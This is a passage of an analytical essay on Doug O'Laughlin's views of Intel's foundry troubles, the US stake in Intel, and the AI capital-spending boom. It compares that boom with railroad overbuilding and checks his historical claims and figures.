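If TSMC has no spare capacity, chip designers have few other places to go. Four former Intel directors wrote in Fortune (2025) that TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's GPUs. They didn't expect its new American factories to solve the problem, because a company has to develop its newest process close to its research teams, and TSMC's are in Taiwan. According to Buteau's summary, O'Laughlin had argued in 2022 that money alone can't rebuild a manufacturing ecosystem somewhere else.

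Intel has the best chance of any American company of offering an alternative. Its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, was trying to turn it from a company that mainly made its own processors into a foundry for others when the board forced him out in December 2024. O'Laughlin responded with *The Death of Intel: When Boards Fail*. Its subtitle, which *The Slow, Grinding Halt of Intel* reproduces, blames Gelsinger's removal on "an incompetent board".

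He mainly complained that the directors had too little experience of running semiconductor companies to oversee such a difficult change. A foundry loses money for years before it becomes profitable, and meanwhile Intel's processor business and shareholders compete with it for cash. Selling parts of the company might raise its value in the short term, but he thought it would damage the foundry. According to MishTalk's *Intel on the Brink of Death Due to Culture Rot*, SemiAnalysis cited the essay in its own attack on Intel's board for cutting factory spending to concentrate on processors.

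News reports the following August supported his suspicion about the board. Its chairman, the investment banker Frank Yeary, had drawn up a plan to leave the foundry business, perhaps by selling it to TSMC, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Stocktwits' *Never Mind Trump*. The board had also stopped the new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, from raising money.

But Intel's problems went well beyond the board. Gelsinger later told the Financial Times that "not a single product was delivered on schedule" in the five years before he returned in 2021, according to Slashdot's *Former CEO Blasts Intel's 'Decay'*. More experienced directors might have noticed sooner, but replacing the board wouldn't have quickly restored the lost engineering skills.

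By August 2025 O'Laughlin wanted the US government to become a shareholder in Intel. In *Intel's One True Stakeholder*, he argued that keeping an advanced foundry in the country could justify public support even if it was expensive, because depending on Taiwan was a strategic risk. He admitted that Intel had served its foundry customers badly, but he proposed finding it more orders, since a foundry can't survive without them. In a passage that The Chip Letter quotes, he suggested that Trump could "bully" Nvidia, Apple, AMD and others into placing orders, and perhaps force the big cloud companies to invest in the factory. Equipment makers could contribute resources in return for approved licences. After that, he wrote, execution would be up to Intel.

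The government took a stake in Intel that same month, on terms described in *US Government Takes 10% Stake in Intel*. It received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The deal gave Intel little new help because the money came from grants that Washington had already awarded. According to The Chip Letter, Intel might need as much as $50 billion. The government also received the right to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of the foundry, which reduces the appeal of a sale like the one Yeary had considered.

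Critics objected to the deal in principle and doubted that it would work. In a Washington Post column quoted in Stratechery's *U.S. Intel*, Scott Lincicome called it "a dangerous turn in American industrial policy". The Economist warned against throwing good money after bad. *Why the US government is not the savior Intel needs* argues that a change of shareholder doesn't bring the foundry any customers. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, replied that the stake was an implicit promise that the foundry would survive. That could matter to a chip designer choosing a manufacturer years in advance, but the designer still needs chips that work and arrive on time.

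The fear of losing taxpayers' money looked weaker by the end of 2025. O'Laughlin's scorecard lists Intel at $37 a share, which would make the government's holding worth about $16 billion. Lincicome's objection to the state owning companies still applies despite the profit. The profit also excludes the costs that O'Laughlin's own plan would impose on any company that Washington pushed into using a worse supplier.

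A higher share price doesn't prove that the foundry has improved, either. In the 2026 outlook, O'Laughlin gave a different reason for optimism: AI chips were filling TSMC's most advanced production lines, and work on PC and phone chips was spilling over to Intel and Samsung. Customers who come to Intel because TSMC is full may leave when TSMC has room again, unless Intel serves them well in the meantime.

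## AI capital spending: the railroad comparison

A chip shortage lasts only while customers keep buying, so O'Laughlin also has to judge how long they can afford to. He treats AI as a capital cycle, in which high expected returns attract investment until capacity exceeds demand and returns fall. He published his first essay on the subject, *Capital Cycles and AI*, on 13 January 2025. On 18 December that year he published *Lessons from History*, a long account of how Americans financed and overbuilt their railroads. By then he thought AI resembled the railroads more than the telecom boom of the late 1990s, because AI spending looked likely to exceed telecom spending and Washington was backing AI much more actively.

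### How a capital cycle works

A capital cycle starts with a shortage. Prices rise, the few suppliers earn a lot, and investors pay for new capacity. Because building takes years, each company makes its plans while prices are still high, and much of the new capacity arrives at about the same time. The Diff's *AWS for Industry, But Better* explains that expected returns fall when available capital grows faster than the opportunities to use it.

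Prices can fall steeply because the owners have already spent the construction money. Suppose a railroad needs $100 per train to cover its debts and running costs, but running the train costs only $20. The railroad is better off accepting $30 than turning the customer away, so two rival lines can bid the price down until neither can pay its lenders. After a bankruptcy, a new owner can buy the track cheaply and make a profit at the lower price, which adds to the pressure on any competitor still carrying its old debts. O'Laughlin's example is freight from Chicago to New York, where the price of sending a hundred pounds of goods fell from 35 cents in 1873 to less than 20 cents in 1886.

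### Track before traffic

After the Civil War the federal government had little cash but plenty of land. It gave railroad companies alternate plots beside each new line, which they sold to settlers or issued securities against. A company therefore earned land by laying track, whether or not anyone wanted to ship goods on it. The Union Pacific and the Central Pacific, racing towards each other for land, passed each other and prepared parallel routes for more than 200 miles before Congress chose a meeting point.

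Insiders could also profit from construction. Thomas Durant controlled the Union Pacific and partly owned Crédit Mobilier, the construction company that overcharged it. He once added a nine-mile loop in Nebraska to collect another $144,000 in bonds and land grants. Some railroads had to create their own customers. The Nation's *Trains in Vain*, a review of the historian Richard White's work, describes how they lured farming families to land too dry to farm.

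O'Laughlin thinks the railroad boom ended because of trouble in the capital markets, not a problem with the technology. Vienna's stock exchange crashed in May 1873, and European investors sold American securities to raise cash. In September the banker Jay Cooke, who was financing a second transcontinental line, the Northern Pacific, ran out of money because he couldn't sell its bonds. His bank closed, and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. By O'Laughlin's figures, railroad construction fell 78% between 1872 and 1875, and half of all railroad bonds defaulted between 1873 and 1879.

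The track stayed in the ground, and people who bought bankrupt railroads in 1878 made some of the era's largest fortunes. Investors then repeated the mistake on a larger scale. By 1893 there were five transcontinental lines, although demand could barely support two, and 74 railroads failed that year. James Hill, who had borrowed little and extended his Great Northern line only when the existing part was profitable, kept making money. Everyone had the same technology, so O'Laughlin's history suggests that owners' survival depended largely on how much they had borrowed.

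### Checking the history

Historians support the broad outline. Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that a third of railroad bonds had stopped paying interest within two years of Cooke's failure. Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2011), in *Corporate bond default risk*, find that defaults from 1873 to 1875 totaled 36% of the value of the American corporate bond market. If a third had failed by 1875, half by 1879 is plausible. The 78% fall in construction is harder to confirm, though Ahamed says work on new lines "ground to a halt".

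O'Laughlin overstates how much land grants paid for the first boom. He calls them the primary source of funding, but Ahamed says bonds financed more than three-quarters of construction. O'Laughlin's own numbers support this. The railroads received about 131 million acres and sold land for roughly $3 an acre, or about $400 million in total. According to Ahamed, the industry spent that much in one year at the peak.

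His account of the crash also starts too late. Ahamed reports that by the beginning of 1873, months before the Vienna crash, Cooke had raised only $14 million of the $100 million he had promised. The Franco-Prussian War had already made European investors cautious, and barely 100 of 350 American railroads were paying dividends. *The Crisis of 1873* (2008), a study of share, option and bond prices, finds that weakening finances at the riskiest railroads created the conditions for the crisis. So the capital markets triggered the crisis, but investors had good reasons to worry about the railroads.

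O'Laughlin is probably wrong about what caused the Vienna crash. He says Austria-Hungary had stopped using silver as money, but it was Germany that was moving from silver to gold at the time. Advisor Perspectives' *The Market Crash of 1873 and the Depression That Wasn’t* (2026) describes a more ordinary buildup, with rising markets and increasingly risky ventures.

### What he concludes about AI

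O'Laughlin believes demand for AI exists but companies always build the supply first. To tell whether they have built too much, he watches prices and usage. The price of a token has to fall as the technology improves, but he would take a price war between AI companies as a sign of a glut. A price war is hard to identify, because OpenAI halved its serving costs in 2026 and could cut prices a long way without losing money. Rental prices for a particular GPU are easier to interpret, since the cost of running an old chip changes little.

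Idle capacity would be an even clearer sign that the boom was over. "When the railroad cars are empty, it is over," O'Laughlin writes. He also recommends tracking the total number of accelerators installed, and SemiAnalysis sells data for this.

Financing was the one constraint on AI that O'Laughlin hadn't foreseen. SemiAnalysis had estimated that the industry could raise about $6 trillion if the hyperscalers reinvested all their free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), borrowed heavily, and used separate companies to keep some debt off their books. The US corporate bond market is only about $11.4 trillion, so he doubted that it could supply its share of that money without new kinds of finance.

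His comparison of the booms' sizes is less reliable. He writes that railroads took 4.8% of national output in the early 1880s, which he converts to $280 billion a year in today's money. On that measure, AI spending of $400 to $500 billion in 2025 had already passed railroad spending. But 4.8% of today's American economy, at roughly $30 trillion a year, would be over $1.4 trillion. He also puts 30 years of railroad investment at $15 to $25 trillion, though $280 billion a year would total only $8.4 trillion. He seems to have mixed inflation-adjusted dollars with shares of the economy. Share of the economy is the better measure of whether a country can afford a boom, and it leaves more room for AI spending to grow than his $280 billion implies.

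O'Laughlin was sure that some companies would go bankrupt, but in December 2025 he didn't think the boom was about to end. He compared it to a party where debt is the alcohol: the more a company borrows, the worse its hangover. He thought only Oracle looked drunk. He expected two or three more interest rate cuts to make borrowing cheaper, and thought the other companies would borrow more to keep up.

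### How the money goes round

In his outlook for Fabricated Knowledge (2026), O'Laughlin described how Nvidia helps finance its own sales. Nvidia buys a stake in a cloud company, which spends the money on Nvidia's GPUs. The cloud company then borrows against the GPUs to buy more. He points out that this is legal and quite normal in a capital cycle. It can even be sensible if outside customers rent the GPUs at a price that covers the debt.

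A hypothetical company shows what happens if they don't. It buys 1,000 GPUs for $40 million, using $10 million from Nvidia and a $30 million loan to be repaid over three years at 10% interest. The GPUs are busy 80% of the time and rent for $3 an hour, so they earn $21 million a year. After $5 million of running costs, the company has $16 million left, which comfortably covers the $13 million it owes in the first year.

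Then a rival opens a large data centre, and the rental price falls to $2. Revenue drops to $14 million, which leaves $9 million after running costs. A one-third drop in price has cut the available cash by 44%. The company still owes $20 million and must pay $12 million of it this year, including interest, so it defaults.

If the GPUs have two useful years left, they will earn about $18 million, and no buyer should pay more than that for them. The lender loses at least $2 million and Nvidia loses its whole stake. Lenders then offer less to other cloud companies with the same chips. Some of those companies have to cancel orders, so Nvidia loses sales even to customers who never missed a payment.

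The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. With four useful years left, they would earn $36 million, and the lender could give the company more time. A long contract at a fixed rent would also protect the company, but only while the customer who signed it can pay.

Telecom suppliers also financed their customers in the 1990s. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, writes that the equipment maker Lucent committed $8.1 billion to customer financing and that 47 of the newer American phone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Nvidia's arrangement is safer for its customers, because a shareholder can't demand repayment, but the sums are much larger. In a post on Nvidia's results, Tunguz puts Nvidia's holdings in its customers at $101 billion and says that buyers were taking 60 days to pay, 15 more than before.

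Money also circulates between cloud companies and AI laboratories. A cloud company invests in a laboratory, which uses the money to rent that company's servers. According to a blog post from IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, much of the demand supposed to justify the spending comes from the two sides trading with each other.

### Oracle, OpenAI and CoreWeave

In O'Laughlin's party metaphor, Oracle is the guest "drinking the hardest". It planned to borrow $100 billion over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI had committed $300 billion to data centres and projected in internal documents that it would use up $115 billion of cash by 2029. Oracle's ability to repay its debts therefore depends partly on a customer that needs outside funding to pay its bills.

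O'Laughlin compares OpenAI to the first transcontinental railroad, whose main product was arguably its own securities. In the railroad essay he jokes that OpenAI's second most popular product must be its shares, and lists $10 billion from Nvidia, $30 billion from SoftBank and $1 billion from Disney. He thinks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cares more about building the technology than about protecting shareholders, and that the company may change its corporate structure many times, but he doesn't predict that it will go bankrupt.

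OpenAI's debts and promises may also protect it for a while. According to TBPN Digest's summary of O'Laughlin's views in October 2025, *Are we in a GPU bubble?*, he thought Altman had tied so many suppliers to OpenAI that they all needed it to survive. This gives them a reason to provide more money when OpenAI runs short, but they would all suffer if they couldn't.

CoreWeave is closest to the invented company. *The Fab visualizations*, an anonymous online book, calls it "a leveraged warehouse of Nvidia silicon" and describes a $2.3 billion loan from 2023 as an early example of its borrowing. O'Laughlin follows the price of credit default swaps on CoreWeave, which insure against its default. The price rose sharply in late 2025 and had eased by the time he wrote his outlook. He wrote that bond investors were asking questions about AI that share investors weren't, and that he planned to watch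 debt more closely than anything else in 2026.

### The boom in 2026

O'Laughlin's forecast for the year was "I think it continues." He had held this view since at least October 2025, when he compared the market to 1998 rather than 1999 and expected the boom to last until late 2026. The boom did continue. Fortune reported in October 2026 that planned capital spending for the year was about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total was about $740 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025.

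In February, when Amazon's spending plan was $200 billion, TBPN's hosts asked O'Laughlin whether the company was exaggerating to look strong. He expected it to spend the full amount, because SemiAnalysis was tracking construction sites and found Amazon roughly on time while nearly every other very large project was late. He admitted that the firm's forecast of Amazon's spending had been too low. Amazon has since raised its plan by a tenth, so he was probably right. His view had changed considerably since October, when he considered Amazon's position in AI weak.

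He predicted even more accurately which companies would start borrowing. In October 2025 he said that Meta and Google had the means to spend more than their free cash flow, and called this "rocket fuel" for the next stage. A year later The Next Web reported that free cash flow had turned negative at both Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. That equals about 40% of the four companies' planned spending, although some of the bonds may replace older debt and Reuters may be counting a slightly different group of companies. Railroads relied on bonds for more than three-quarters of their spending, but the gap is closing quickly.

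Cheap money doesn't explain all of the borrowing. Ahamed wrote in June that war in the Middle East had raised the risk premium on long-term interest rates worldwide. Companies borrowed anyway, which suggests that O'Laughlin's other reason, the fear of falling behind, was stronger than his argument required.

By late October, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments at the four companies and Oracle. Some run for 30 years and some have nothing to do with AI, but the total is half of the $6 trillion that SemiAnalysis thought the industry could raise. In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one part was more likely to spread. O'Laughlin had raised essentially the same worry a year earlier.

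### Revenue and the life of a chip

Outside customers now spend enough on AI that the loops can't account for all the demand. The writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic together by July 2026. That total is rough because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal, but had hardly changed in two months. In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it still needs investors to help pay its suppliers.

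Whether $100 billion is enough depends on how long the equipment lasts. The four companies' 2026 spending would cost about $123 billion a year if spread over six years and $247 billion if spread over three, a difference that matters more than most arguments about demand. In either case, they will have another year's purchases to pay for in 2027. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies because they also sell computing to thousands of other customers, use it in their own products, and spend part of the money on buildings that last for decades.

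In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, gives AI chips a useful life of only one to three years because they wear out and newer ones replace them. Railroad track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s. If a bust came in 2027, he argues, two-year-old H100s would be nearly worthless, so new companies couldn't build on what was left, as buyers of failed railroads did.

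This is the weakest part of the railroad comparison, and O'Laughlin gives it little weight. Old chips commanded higher prices in 2026 than Kshirsagar's estimate would suggest. In February O'Laughlin said that rents for the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, had "massively firmed up". They had been falling earlier, and FXStreet's *We're building infrastructure for demand that may never materialize* quotes SemiAnalysis describing "a buyers' market". An old chip that earns good money in a shortage may earn very little in a glut, so lenders who use today's rents to estimate a chip's life are assuming that the shortage will last.

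### Would a bust leave anything useful?

Investors can lose money on a technology that makes other people richer. Krugman, in *When the Chips Are Down*, is impressed by what AI can do but notes that amazing technologies don't always pay their investors well. Kshirsagar thinks AI could turn out differently, because cloud companies may keep gains that railroads had to leave to their customers. A railroad charged by weight and distance and couldn't easily start farming when a farmer did well, but a cloud company can see which AI applications are popular and sell its own versions.

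The economist Ricardo Caballero offers a more hopeful theory in the June 2026 version of *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, where he argues that a "temporary overvaluation" can leave an economy permanently richer in capital. High share prices encourage companies to build. The new capital shifts income to its owners, who save a lot, and their saving lowers interest rates. If this goes far enough, the economy can support the larger stock of capital even after share prices fall. Caballero kept the mechanism in the July version but wrote of an "optimistic valuation" instead of a bubble.

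Short-lived chips make this harder but don't refute it, because the savings could pay for replacements. Five years after construction stops, a 30-year railroad still has most of its life ahead, while a data centre full of three-year chips needs new ones before it can do competitive work. Capital that lasts isn't necessarily useful, either. Richard White, the historian of the transcontinentals, thinks much of what they did to the American West might have been better left undone, according to MPR News' *The Transcontinental Railroads* (2015).

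Whether AI is already a bubble depends partly on the definition. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, and says that American shares have met that definition for some time. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes a bubble in share prices from one in construction, where companies build far more than customers need. Rising GPU rents are evidence against a construction bubble but don't help much in judging whether there is one in share prices.

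O'Laughlin doesn't really dispute the word "bubble." In the 2026 outlook he wrote that a bubble was probably "the most logical path" for chips and AI, and he was optimistic about chip shares for that reason. This can be a reasonable position for an investor who sells in time, but that requires reliable warning signs. O'Laughlin looks for them in the debt markets, a choice that has some support from 1873, when option prices showed growing concern about the most indebted railroads before the crash. But the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt also jumped in late 2025, and an investor who sold everything then would have missed another year of the boom.
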